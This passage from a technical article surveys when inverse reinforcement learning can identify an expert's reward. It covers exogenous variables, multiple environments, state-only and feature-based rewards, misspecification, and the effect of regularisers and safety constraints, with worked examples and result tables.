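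The agent can stay where it is on this grid by pushing against an edge. Without this option, it would alternate between white and black squares, as in the chessboard example, and no number of experts would make the reward identifiable.

### Variables the agent cannot influence

The colour of the square in such a grid is an exogenous variable, which is a part of the state whose next value depends only on its present value, not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. Rolland and colleagues give the weather, customer demand and stock market fluctuations as common examples. An exogenous variable may affect everything else in the environment, and it may follow different laws in different environments. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state contains such a variable, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

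Let e be the exogenous variable and h(e) any function of it, such as a bonus of 5 whenever it rains. In environment i, let wᵢ(e) be the expected discounted sum of all the bonuses from now on, when the variable's present value is e. It satisfies

wᵢ(e) = h(e) + γᵢ × (the expected value of wᵢ at the next step).

The expectation on the right is the same for every action because the agent cannot influence e. Moving it to the left side gives h = wᵢ − γᵢPᵢwᵢ for every state and action, so h is in Uᵢ. Although wᵢ may differ between environments, h is the same in every one, so it lies in the intersection of the shaping subspaces. If e can take q values, at least q dimensions of the reward, including the constant, remain unidentified.

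An observer can therefore learn from behaviour how a farmer responds to rain, but never whether the farmer likes it. This part of the ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of what the farmer will do as long as nobody can change the weather. It would matter if the farmer could pay for cloud seeding, because rain would then no longer be exogenous.

### Predicting behaviour in one new environment

An observer who wants to predict behaviour in one particular environment needs less than the full reward. Suppose the observer has watched experts in environments 1 and 2, picks any reward that explains both, and computes the best policy for it in environment 3. Rolland and colleagues say that the first two environments generalise to the third if this policy is always optimal for the true reward as well. They prove that this is the case if and only if

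rank [ B₁ B₂ ] = rank [ B₁ B₂ 0 ; B₁ 0 B₃ ] − n.

When both sides of this equation are subtracted from 2n, the left side becomes 2n − rank [ B₁ B₂ ], the number of dimensions that stay hidden after watching two experts. The right side becomes 3n minus the rank of the larger matrix, the number that would stay hidden after watching three. So if the equation holds, watching a third expert, in environment 3, would not narrow down the reward any further.

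U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ U₃ is contained in U₁ ∩ U₂, so if the two have the same dimension, they are equal and U₁ ∩ U₂ lies inside U₃. Every reward that fits the first two policies then differs from the true one only by potential shaping in environment 3, which does not affect the policy there. If the equation fails, some reward fits the first two experts' policies exactly but gives the wrong policy in the third environment. The observer can check the equation before seeing anyone act, because it involves only transition probabilities and discount factors.

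With a single observed expert, the condition reduces to U₁ = U₃, which is very restrictive. In the two-state example, it fails for the swapped environment. It holds for the slowed-down environment only if the agent there is more patient by just the right amount.

Rolland and colleagues tested their condition in two environments with exogenous variables. The first adds wind to the grid of 100 squares. The wind pushes the agent one square further after each move, and its direction is part of the state, which makes 400 states. Each expert faces a different distribution of wind directions. Adding experts narrowed down the reward, but only up to the fourth. Full identification was impossible, as the theorem implies. With four experts, the condition for generalising to a new wind distribution held. The recovered reward was wrong, but it gave the same policy as the true reward under a new distribution.

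They conjecture that the number four is linked to the number of values the wind can take. This is plausible, because 400 states on 100 squares gives four wind directions. A distribution over four directions is a list of four probabilities, and any fifth list is a weighted combination of four linearly independent ones, with weights that sum to one. The transition probabilities in the fifth environment are then the same combination of those in the first four, so a fifth expert can add little new information.

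The second environment is a standard model of corporate investment. A firm observes its capital and productivity, then chooses a rate of investment to try to maximise discounted profits. Productivity is exogenous and fluctuates at random. Capital and productivity each have 20 levels, so there are 400 states. The two experts were firms whose productivity shocks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. The rank was 552 rather than the required 799, which left 800 − 552 = 248 dimensions undetermined. One expert alone would have left 400. Productivity accounts for at least 20 of the 248, because it is exogenous and has 20 levels.

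Even so, by observing the two firms, the observer could predict how a third would invest without knowing what any of them earned from investing. The third firm's shocks had a standard deviation of 0.6, fifteen times that of the more volatile of the two. To recover the profit function, Rolland and colleagues had to assume that it was a combination of three known accounting quantities.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that two experts with different discount factors in one environment generalise to every other discount factor if one action a₀ commutes with all the others, meaning that taking a₀ and then another action leads to the same distribution over states as the reverse order. A third discount factor then adds no information, because the agent has no more influence two steps ahead than one step ahead. To see this, suppose z is a function whose expected next value y is the same for all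 actions, so that y = P_{a₀} z. The expected next value of y under an action a is P_a y = P_a P_{a₀} z. Because a₀ commutes with a, this equals P_{a₀} P_a z = P_{a₀} y, which does not depend on a.

Except at the edges, moves on a grid commute, because up and then right leads to the same square as right and then up. In the windy grid, two discount factors still generalised to a third despite the edges, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It cannot simply be dropped, however, because in the three-state environment where both actions lead to the third state equally often, the actions do not commute and two discount factors do not generalise to a third.

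### Choosing the environments

In all these results, the observer takes the environments as given. Amin and Singh had earlier studied an observer who chooses them, as a psychologist does when building mazes for a mouse. Their agent maximises its reward perfectly, without an entropy bonus, and its reward depends only on the state. Each experiment gives only inequalities on the reward, whereas an entropy-regularised agent would give equations, so two environments are typically not enough. Amin and Singh prove that if the observer can try every environment, only the reward's scale and an additive constant remain unknown.

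They also show that a few well-chosen experiments are enough if the observer can set the transition probabilities freely. The procedure has two stages:

- The observer first finds the best and the worst state by a knockout tournament. For each pair of states, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the other state of the pair, so its choice shows which it prefers. One experiment can test all the pairs at once and eliminates half of the candidates.
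- The observer then offers the agent a gamble in each remaining state. One action keeps it there for ever. The other sends it permanently to the worst state with probability p and to the best state with probability 1 − p. If the agent takes the gamble, the state is worth no more than the average of the two outcomes. By adjusting p after each choice, the observer can find the point at which the agent is indifferent.

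If the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, each state is worth 1 − p at the point of indifference. The second stage runs a binary search in all states at once, so the number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the desired accuracy. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 21 experiments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven for the gambles.

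Experimenters cannot send a mouse from one corner of a cage to the opposite one at will, but they can move walls. Amin and Singh therefore simulated an agent in mazes on a grid of 100 squares, in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. A greedy algorithm chose each new maze to maximize the volume of candidate rewards that was guaranteed to be ruled out, whatever the agent then did. Amin and Singh prove that if some method can guarantee a certain reduction in this volume with a given number of mazes, the greedy algorithm can nearly match that reduction with only a logarithmic factor more mazes.

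They measured success by the largest error on any square. With a single maze, this error was above 5 even for the best of the many combinations of maze and selection rule they tried. After 25 mazes, the greedy algorithm had reduced it to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The greedy algorithm had reached 0.97 after 16 mazes and was still improving, while the random methods had almost stopped improving, probably because typical random mazes provided no further information.

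A follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), turned the observer into an assistant that acts on a person's behalf in a series of tasks. The reward has one part that belongs to the person and stays the same, and another that comes with each task. The assistant tries to minimise the number of tasks in which it surprises the person by acting worse than they would have. Later work, such as *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also lets the learner choose the environments in which the expert demonstrates.

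## What is gained by knowing the form of the objective?

A second environment helps because few changes to the reward leave behaviour unchanged in both. An observer with only one environment can also narrow down the possible rewards by assuming something about the reward's form, for instance that it depends only on the state.

If the observer knows that the true reward r belongs to a linear subspace W, the remaining candidates are those in r + (U ∩ W), or r + (K ∩ W) in a task of fixed length. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if the intersection contains only constant vectors. Shehab and colleagues note that the same reasoning works for any set of allowed rewards, not only subspaces.

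Some restrictions help very little. Suppose an observer of the two-state example knows only that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The rewards (0, 1, 0, 1) + t × (0.1, 0, 1, −0.9) can be shifted by a constant to satisfy this exactly when t is between 0 and about 1.05. Across these rewards, the predicted probability that the agent will head for state 1 after the swap ranges from 27% to 71%. Equations can narrow the possibilities much more, because they remove whole dimensions. Economists, for example, often fix the reward of one action.

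### Rewards that depend only on the state

A state-only reward has the form r(s,a) = f(s), or Ef in matrix notation. Adding a hidden change Ew − γPw keeps the reward state-only if the change is the same for every action in a state. The term Ew always is, so the condition is

P_a w = P_b w, for all actions a and b,

where P_a is again the transition matrix of action a. In other words, w must be a function whose expected next value the agent cannot influence. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only ones with this property. Equivalently, the null spaces of the matrices P_a − P_b have only the constant vectors in common.

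They also show how to test whether any state-only reward fits a policy. Such a reward is the same for every action a as for some reference action a₀, so it cancels when we subtract one policy formula from the other:

λ log(π(a|s)/π(a₀|s)) = γ Σ (P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a₀)) v(s').

The observer knows the left side, so there are n(m − 1) equations in the n unknown values v(s'). Some state-only reward explains the policy if and only if these equations have a solution.

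In the two-state example, P_a − P_b = [ 1 −1 ; −1 1 ], whose null space contains only constant vectors. The equations are −0.9 = 0.9(v(0) − v(1)) for state 0 and 0.9 = 0.9(v(1) − v(0)) for state 1. Both give v(1) = v(0) + 1, and substituting this into the policy formula gives a reward that is 1 higher in state 1 than in state 0. Only t = 0 on the line of candidates qualifies.

The same matrix determined whether two discount factors were enough, and Rolland and colleagues point out that the two conditions coincide. This is because an agent with a discount factor of zero cares only about the immediate reward, so it chooses at random in every state exactly when the reward is state-only. Assuming a state-only reward is therefore equivalent to observing a second expert who has a discount factor of zero and chooses at random.

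### Linked states

Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier proposed a condition that one can check on a diagram of the environment. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. If x is linked to y and y to z, then x is also linked to z. They call an environment decomposable if all its states are linked. They argue that, for a hidden change to remain state-only, w must take the same value in all states that can follow a given state. If all states are linked, w must then be constant.

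This argument works when the agent chooses which of those states comes next, but not when chance decides. Cao and colleagues give a counterexample in which the agent has only one action, which can lead from any state to any other. All the states are linked, but the agent never makes a choice, so its behaviour contains no information about the reward. With random transitions, only the average of w over the next states has to be the same for every action.

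Cao and colleagues correct the statement by assuming that either the transitions are deterministic or, in each state, the actions' vectors of transition probabilities have a rank equal to the number of possible next states. Under this assumption, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. The chessboard fails this condition because its squares are linked only to squares of the same colour. If the agent could stand still on one square, that square would be linked to its neighbours, and the reward would be identifiable even in an endless task.

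Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace decomposability with a rank condition. They average the transition matrices over the expert's choice of action and require that the result, minus the identity matrix, have rank n − 1. They use random matrix theory to show that large random environments almost always meet this condition, and conclude that reward recovery is robust in them.

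However, the condition isn't sufficient. It holds whenever the agent can get from any state to any other, as it can in both the chessboard and the one-action counterexample. Averaging over actions discards the comparison between them, which is the only source of information about w. Large random environments with at least two actions almost always satisfy the correct condition, but not robustly. In the random model that Zhang and colleagues use, each action spreads the agent almost evenly over all states, so the entries of P_a − P_b are of order 1/n and its singular values shrink at least as fast as 1/√n. An error in the estimated policy therefore distorts the recovered reward more in larger environments.

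### An algorithm for state-only rewards

Fu and colleagues built the state-only assumption into an algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from those of a learner, while the learner tries to imitate the expert well enough to fool the classifier. The classifier's score for a step from s to s' has the form

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

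so that h can absorb any potential shaping and g can represent the reward. In deterministic environments where all states are linked and the true reward is state-only, they prove that perfect training makes g equal to the reward and h equal to the value function, each up to a constant.

They tested this in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the agent was rewarded in only one state. The algorithm recovered the true reward when g depended only on the state. When g could also depend on the action, it returned a shaped reward. After the transition probabilities were changed, the state-only reward led to optimal behaviour, but the shaped one did little better than random choice.

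In a harder test, the algorithm learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot that could run. Fu and colleagues then disabled two of the robot's legs. A new policy trained on the learned state-only reward scored 130, compared with −59 for a copy of the old policy and 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. The learned reward transferred much better than the old policy, but it was far from a full substitute for the true reward.

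Fu and colleagues claim that a reward can transfer to every environment only if it depends on the state alone. This is true of rewards r(s,a), because any preference between actions affects behaviour in an environment where all actions have the same effect. But the claim fails for rewards that depend on the next state, because potential shaping defined on transitions leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every environment.

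### Rewards built from known features

A reward may depend on the action, but only through a few measurable quantities called features. Let F be a matrix with nm rows and d linearly independent columns, one for each feature, and suppose that r = Fθ for an unknown list of weights θ. A hidden change must then lie in both U and the image of F. Researchers also use such features when the agent faces safety constraints.

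For two experts, Rolland and colleagues put this condition in terms of the rank of

[ B₁ B₂ 0 ; B₁ 0 F ],

where B₁ and B₂ are again E − γP for each expert. This is their matrix for three experts with F in place of B₃. If the constant vector is a combination of the features, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n + d − 1. If it is not, a rank of 2n + d means that the observer can recover the reward exactly.

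Adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot fix the reward's zero point. The observer's assumption that the reward is a combination of the features makes exact recovery possible, because the shifted reward is no longer such a combination. For example, if the only feature in the two-state example is (0, 1, 0, 1), the observer finds a weight of 1 from the behaviour. Adding 5 to every entry of the reward gives (5, 6, 5, 6), which is not a multiple of the feature.

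Rolland and colleagues applied the theorem to their model of corporate investment, in which observing two firms had left 248 dimensions of the reward undetermined. They assumed that profit was a combination of three accounting quantities: sales, capital after depreciation, and investment. The true weights were 1, 1 and −1. The rank rose to 803 = 2 × 400 + 3, and the observer could recover the profit function exactly. One reason is that the features rule out a reward that depends on productivity alone. Behaviour can never reveal such a reward because productivity is exogenous.

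But the full rank depends on how the model was converted to a finite grid. In the original equations, next period's capital k' is the sum of two features, depreciated capital and investment. Present capital k is a multiple of depreciated capital, so k − γk' is a combination of features. It is also a potential shaping term. Adding it to profit changes the weights but not the investment of either firm, because the firms differ only in the volatility of their productivity. The full rank must therefore come from the conversion, which divides capital into 20 levels. With the original equations, the observer would need further information to recover the weights, such as the behaviour of a firm with a different discount factor.

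### Two landmarks on a grid

Shehab and colleagues tested features in the grid of 25 squares with a wall along the left column, where an unrestricted reward is not identifiable. They assumed that the reward depended only on the agent's distances to a burger joint and a vehicle charging station, counted in horizontal and vertical steps, which left two unknown weights. They computed the intersection of K with the image of F for four placements of these landmarks.

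For three placements, the intersection contained only the zero vector, so the reward is exactly recoverable, because the constant vector is not a combination of the features. For the remaining placement, the intersection consisted of the constant vectors, so the reward is identifiable only up to a constant. A combination of the two distances is constant only when the landmarks are in opposite corners, where the distances always add up to 8.

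They also write that any placement of the landmarks makes the reward identifiable, which conflicts with their earlier conclusion that rewards along the left column can change arbitrarily without affecting behaviour. Suppose one landmark is in the left column and the other is in the next square to the right. The first landmark is one step farther away than the second from every square outside the column, and one step nearer from every square in it. The difference between the two features is a constant plus a change confined to the left column. If such changes do not affect behaviour, the observer cannot determine the two weights separately.

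### Rewards that change over time

If the reward can change at every decision, Tn of its dimensions cannot be recovered from behaviour. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay reduce this number by assuming either that the reward changes rarely or that it is always a combination of the same few features, which the observer does not know in advance.

Finding the reward with the fewest changes means making as many of the differences between successive rewards zero as possible. Sparsity problems like this are usually hard, but the algorithm that works backwards from the end of the task solves this one exactly, because of potential shaping. Suppose a fixed reward explains the decisions in some interval when the values of the states after the interval are v. If those values are v' instead, the reward plus Ew − γPw, where w = v' − v, explains the same decisions. The rewards chosen for later intervals therefore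 never affect how far back the interval before them can extend, but they do affect which reward the algorithm returns for it, so errors carry backwards. The published proof changes only the last reward in the interval, which would make the reward vary within it. Adding the same shaping term to every reward in the interval fixes the proof.

For the second assumption, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay arrange the rewards r_0, …, r_{T−1} as the columns of a matrix. If the rewards are all linear combinations of k features, the matrix has rank at most k. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard substitute that makes the problem convex.

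Shehab, Tercan and Ozay tested this on a grid of 25 squares with five actions and 50 decisions. The agent was attracted to a home square and a water square, and the strength of each attraction varied randomly over time. The policy supplies 50 × 25 × 4 = 5,000 independent numbers, while a 125 by 50 matrix of rank 2 has only 346, so a false reward of this form is unlikely to fit by chance. The recovered features closely matched the true ones, but different pairs of features can generate the same rewards, and they used the true features to choose which pair to compare. An observer without that knowledge would learn which rewards the features can generate, but not that the features were home and water.

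They also tested the learned rewards in two new grids, one with barriers and one with squares that are hard to leave. The table gives the average log-likelihood that each method's policy assigned to the behaviour of an agent with the true reward. Higher numbers are better.

| Source of the policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Reward from few unknown features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
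| Earlier method for time-varying rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum-entropy method with a fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Copy of the old policy | −1.285 | −1.302 |

With barriers, copying the old policy worked better than either earlier method for learning rewards. The new method came close to the true reward in both grids, although it was given the exact policy. The model also assumes that the agent knows in advance how its reward will change, so the agent plans for thirst before it is thirsty, whereas a person surprised by thirst would behave differently.

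### When the assumed form is wrong

Real experts' objectives seldom fit the assumed form exactly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that features inevitably leave out things the expert cared about. Restricting the objective to the assumed form can then lead to a unique but wrong answer.

In the two-state example, suppose the agent likes particular moves, so its true reward is (0.1, 1, 1, 0.1), but the observer assumes a state-only reward. The policy is the same as before, so the equations again have the solution v(1) = v(0) + 1, and the observer concludes that the agent values state 1. The rank condition holds and the fit is perfect, but the observer predicts that the agent will head for state 1 about 71% of the time after the swap, when the true figure is 29%.

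The equations reveal a wrong restriction only if they have no solution. They have a solution whenever the true reward is an allowed reward plus a shaping term, so that it lies in U + W. If the space W of allowed rewards has dimension d, the policy must satisfy nm − n − d + dim(U ∩ W) independent conditions. For an identifiable state-only reward, there are nm − 2n + 1 conditions, the same number as for two experts who share a reward. In a large environment, most arbitrary departures from the assumed form will violate at least one condition.

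The only test in the two-state example is whether the log-odds of heading for state 1 are the same from both states. If they were 0.9 from state 0 and 0.5 from state 1, no state-only reward would fit. In such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest the least-squares solution, which makes the reward depend as little as possible on the action. Here it gives v(1) − v(0) ≈ 0.78.

Tests on a single policy cannot detect an error that consists entirely of potential shaping, however many are run. Some of these errors are harmless. An agent that receives g(s') on arriving in a state s' behaves like one that receives g(s)/γ for being in a state s. An observer who assumes the second reward when the agent has the first is wrong about when the agent is rewarded, but still predicts its behaviour correctly under any transition probabilities, provided the discount factor stays the same. The agent that likes particular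 moves is different, because it still prefers the same actions when their effects change. Observing it in the swapped environment would expose the mistake, since no state-only reward explains its behaviour in both environments.

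## What changes with other regularisers, with none, and with safety constraints?

An entropy-regularised agent gives every action positive probability, so each observed probability supplies an equation for the reward. Many real agents never take some of the available actions, and others act under limits unrelated to their preferences, such as a speed limit for a driver or a maximum dose for a doctor. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work out which rewards fit the behaviour in all of these cases. An action that the agent never takes, or a limit that it has reached, replaces an equation with an inequality. The observer then learns only a lower bound on some combination of rewards.

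### Choosing an occupancy measure

A policy determines its occupancy measure μ, the discounted share of time that the agent spends in each state-action pair. Conversely, μ determines the policy in every state the agent visits, because π(a|s) is μ(s,a) divided by the total for all actions in s. We can therefore treat the agent as choosing μ directly. It maximises

⟨r, μ⟩ − f(μ)

over all μ that have no negative entries and satisfy (E − γP)ᵀμ = (1 − γ)ν₀. The function f is the regulariser, a convex penalty. For the entropy bonus, f(μ) = λ Σ μ(s,a) log π(a|s), summing over states and actions. With f = 0, the agent is an ordinary maximiser of discounted reward.

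This change of variable makes the problem much easier to analyse because the agent's objective is concave in μ and the feasible set has flat sides, so any μ that no small change can improve is optimal. The same can fail for policies, because the objective is generally not concave in the policy.

Safety limits fit into the same framework. Limit i assigns a cost Ψᵢ(s,a) to each state-action pair and requires the average cost ⟨Ψᵢ, μ⟩ to be at most bᵢ. If the cost is 1 in certain squares of a grid and 0 elsewhere, the limit caps the share of time the agent may spend in those squares. Limit i is binding if ⟨Ψᵢ, μ⟩ = bᵢ.

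Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if the penalty on the action probabilities is strictly convex, f is strictly convex over occupancy measures, so the agent has only one optimal μ. Two different occupancy measures must come from policies that differ in some state that both visit, and the strict convexity of the penalty applies there. Their proof claims that f is strictly convex over all vectors with no negative entries, which is false because doubling μ doubles f, but they need the claim only for occupancy measures.

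### Normal cones

Suppose f is differentiable and the agent chooses μ. If it shifts slightly towards another feasible μ', its score changes at the rate ⟨r − ∇f(μ), μ' − μ⟩. So μ is optimal exactly when

⟨r − ∇f(μ), μ' − μ⟩ ≤ 0 for every feasible μ'.

The normal cone at μ is the set of vectors whose inner product with every feasible move μ' − μ is zero or negative. The condition is that r − ∇f(μ) belongs to this cone.

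The feasible set is like a flat tabletop with a raised rim, and the agent's choice is like a ball on the table. The vector r − ∇f(μ) is the force on the ball. In the middle of the table, the ball stays at rest only if the force is perpendicular to the surface. At the rim, it also stays at rest if the force presses it outwards against the rim, and in a corner the force may press it against both sides. The normal cone at a point consists of all the forces that leave the ball at rest there. An observer who sees the ball at rest in the middle knows that there is no sideways force. If the ball is resting against the rim, there may be an outward force, but the observer can't tell how strong it is.

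In the two-state example, if the agent can start in either state, the tabletop is a quadrilateral in four-dimensional space. It has one edge for each state-action pair that the agent can leave unused and one corner for each deterministic policy. The directions perpendicular to it form the two-dimensional shaping subspace U.

Three kinds of vector belong to the normal cone:

- Any element of U, in either direction, because U is perpendicular to every difference between occupancy measures.
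- Any positive multiple of Ψᵢ, if limit i is binding. No feasible move can increase a cost that has already reached its limit.
- Any vector that is negative for one unused state-action pair and zero elsewhere. The agent can't use the pair less than never, so every feasible move leaves its share unchanged or raises it.

Sums of these vectors also belong to the cone, and a standard result on sets with flat sides shows that it contains nothing else. The theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour follows. The rewards that explain μ are exactly those of the form

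∇f(μ) + u + Σ cᵢΨᵢ − d,

where u is in U, the numbers cᵢ are zero or positive and are zero for limits that are not binding, and d has no negative entries and is zero for every pair the agent uses. If f has a kink at μ, any subgradient can replace the gradient, meaning the slope of any plane that touches the graph of f at μ and never rises above it.

The theorem assumes that some feasible behaviour uses every state-action pair and stays strictly below every limit. An absolute ban on entering a state violates this assumption. The agent's behaviour then contains no information about the rewards in the forbidden state.

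### Steep regularisers

A regulariser is steep if its gradient grows without bound as the probability of any action approaches zero. Entropy has this property because its gradient is λ log π. If an agent with a steep regulariser left an action unused, a tiny amount of probability on that action would improve its score at an unlimited rate, more than enough to outweigh any finite difference in reward. So the agent uses every action, and d is zero. Without binding limits, the rewards that fit are then

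∇f(μ) + U,

an affine subspace that contains the true reward. The result of Cao and colleagues is the special case in which f comes from entropy. All the rank conditions for endless tasks carry over to other steep regularisers, because they depend only on U.

Relative entropy is also steep. It penalises the agent for departing from a default policy π₀, which can represent habit or prior training. The rewards that fit are λ log(π/π₀) + U, so an observer must know π₀ to recover them. An agent with reward r and default policy π₀ behaves exactly like an entropy-regularised agent with reward r + λ log π₀. In the two-state example, an agent with zero reward and a default policy of heading for state 1 with probability 0.71 fits the observed behaviour perfectly.

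### Regularisers that let actions disappear

The simplest regulariser that is not steep is half the sum of squared probabilities. Apart from a constant, it is the negative of the sparse Tsallis entropy, which researchers use to model agents that ignore poor actions.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare it with entropy in an environment with one state and two actions, whose true rewards are 0 and 2. Only the gap g between the two rewards can affect behaviour. With λ = 1, an entropy-regularised agent takes the second action with probability e²/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.88, and the log-odds give the gap of 2 exactly. With the squared penalty, the agent takes the second action with probability p to maximise

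gp − (p² + (1 − p)²)/2.

The solution is p = (1 + g)/2 as long as g is between −1 and 1. At g = 1 the agent stops using the first action, and a larger gap does not change the policy. The true gap of 2 therefore leads to the policy (0, 1), and the observer can conclude only that the gap is at least 1. This follows from the theorem, since the reward of an unused action could be lower by any amount without changing the policy.

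Behaviour can remain informative if the agent's preferences are mild. In the two-state example, an agent with the squared penalty and λ = 1 heads for state 1 95% of the time. It still uses every action, so the rewards that fit its behaviour form the usual affine subspace. But if the reward in state 1 rises from 1 to about 1.11 or more, the agent always heads for state 1. A reward of 2 leads to the same behaviour as a reward of 100, so the observer can't tell them apart even when they know λ.

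As long as the agent uses at least one action in every state, each unused action turns one of the n(m − 1) equations into an inequality and so adds one dimension to the set of rewards that fit. The hidden changes in reward then depend on which actions the agent drops, and so on the unknown reward, as well as on the environment, whereas with a steep regulariser they depend only on the environment. But with a bounded gradient, small errors in very low estimated probabilities matter less than they do with a logarithm.

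### Is strong convexity enough?

Rolland and colleagues remark that their conditions for several experts remain valid if any strongly convex, differentiable function replaces the entropy. A function is strongly convex if it curves upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola. The squared penalty has both properties, yet when it is used in the one-state example, the size of the gap cannot be recovered from the agent's behaviour.

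They write the policy in each state as a function of the action values Q(s,a) and then invert this function. This works only if action values that differ by more than a constant shift always give different policies. The squared penalty violates this condition, since every gap of 1 or more gives the policy (0, 1). The remark is therefore compatible with the theorem if the regulariser is steep, or if the experts use every action, which an observer can check from their policies. Rolland and colleagues exclude deterministic policies from their extension, but a strongly convex regulariser can itself produce one.

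Their equation for the reward also needs a correction. For a general penalty Ω on the action probabilities, an agent that uses every action satisfies

Q(s,a) − v(s) = ∇Ω(π)(a) + Ω(π) − Σ π(a'|s) ∇Ω(π)(a'), summing over actions a',

which agrees with the gradient that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compute for f. Rolland and colleagues have only the first term on the right. For entropy, the other two add up to the constant −λ, so leaving them out does no harm. For the squared penalty they add up to −(λ/2) Σ π(a'|s)², which can vary between states. The observer knows the policy and can include them, and the rank conditions stay the same, but without them the recovered reward may be wrong.

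Two experts can sometimes make up for each other's unused actions. Let B₁ and B₂ again be E − γP for each expert. If the rows of [B₁ B₂] for the state-action pairs that both experts use have rank 2n − 1, they determine both value functions up to the usual constant. Each expert's policy then gives the reward of every pair that expert uses, so the reward is identifiable up to a constant if every pair is used by at least one expert.

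### No regulariser

If f = 0, the gradient is zero, and without safety limits the rewards that fit are the vectors u − d. Writing u as Ev − γPv gives

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s') − d(s,a).

For the actions that the expert takes, d is zero and this is the ordinary Bellman equation, so v is the expert's value function. For every other action, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state is at most v(s). The observer thus learns only that no alternative is better than what the expert does.

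These are the inequalities that Ng and Russell derived in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They considered a reward R that depends only on the state and named the actions so that the expert always takes a₁. The value function is then v = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix, and the conditions become

(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a.

Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive these conditions directly from Bellman optimality. Because the reward depends only on the state, it cancels when actions are compared, leaving the requirement that a₁ lead to next states with at least as high an average value as any other action.

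In the two-state example, a perfect maximiser always heads for state 1. If the reward may also depend on the action, the conditions are

r(0,a) ≤ 0.1 r(0,b) + 0.9 r(1,a) and r(1,b) ≤ 1.9 r(1,a) − 0.9 r(0,b).

The true reward satisfies both inequalities by a margin of 0.9. Because the conditions are inequalities rather than equations, the rewards that fit fill a four-dimensional region, whereas those that fit the entropy-regularised agent form a plane. If the reward depends only on the state, both inequalities require only that state 1 be worth at least as much as state 0.

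*Reward Compatibility* (2025) calls the set of all objectives that an expert may be optimising the "feasible set". For an unregularised agent without constraints, this set is a cone, meaning that if r is in it, so is every positive multiple of r. It always contains the zero reward, under which every policy is optimal. It also contains all of U, whose elements make every policy optimal in the observed environment but not necessarily in others. In the two-state example, all policies are equally good in the original environment under the reward k × (0.1, 0, 1, −0.9), for any k > 0. In the swapped environment, an agent that starts in state 0 earns 10k if it stays there for ever, but −8k if it moves to state 1 and stays there.

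This is a problem for cautious methods that look for a policy that performs acceptably under every feasible reward. Because k can be arbitrarily large, the worst-case loss from moving to state 1 is unbounded. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses such rewards, which make every policy optimal in the observed environment, to argue that worst-case methods need to restrict the feasible set to a bounded region.

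An algorithm that looks for any feasible reward may also return a useless one. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), a linear-programming solver can do this, depending on its objective or how it breaks ties. One remedy in that paper is to require the inequalities to hold with some margin for actions that no demonstrator takes, which moves the solution away from the edge of the feasible set. Another is to use information about how much better one demonstrator is than another. A margin rules out the zero reward and all of U, but it does not determine the true size of any preference. In the two-state example, a margin of 0.5 still allows rewards of 1, 2 or 100 in state 1.

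### When a limit looks like a preference

Suppose the entropy-regularised agent with rewards 0 and 2 is allowed to take the second action at most three quarters of the time. Without this limit, it would choose that action 88% of the time, so the limit binds and its policy is (1/4, 3/4). An observer who doesn't know about the limit would infer a reward gap of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 from the log-odds, instead of the true gap of 2.

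The missing 0.90 is the limit's multiplier, the rate at which the agent's score would rise if someone relaxed the limit slightly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that with a strictly convex regulariser, an agent under safety limits behaves exactly like an unconstrained agent whose reward is

r − Σ ξᵢΨᵢ, summing over limits i,

where ξᵢ ≥ 0 is the multiplier of limit i. An observer who ignores the limits will therefore often find a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly. Once the limit is gone, the agent takes the second action 88% of the time, but this observer still predicts 75%.

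An observer who knows about the limit correctly concludes that the gap is at least 1.10. Every such gap leads to the policy (1/4, 3/4), because the limit prevents a stronger preference from changing the policy further. The observer can predict the effect of a stricter limit, since the agent would go up to the new limit under all these rewards, but not the effect of a looser one, since the rewards would then lead to different behaviour.

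The table shows what the observer can infer when the true gap is 2 and λ = 1, assuming the observer knows the agent's regulariser and limit.

| Regulariser | Limit on the second action | Probability of the second action | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | none | 0.88 | exactly 2 |
| Entropy | 3/4 | 0.75 | at least 1.10 |
| Squared penalty | none | 1 | at least 1 |
| Squared penalty | 3/4 | 0.75 | at least 0.5 |
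| None | none | 1 | at least 0 |
| None | 3/4 | 0.75 | at least 0 |

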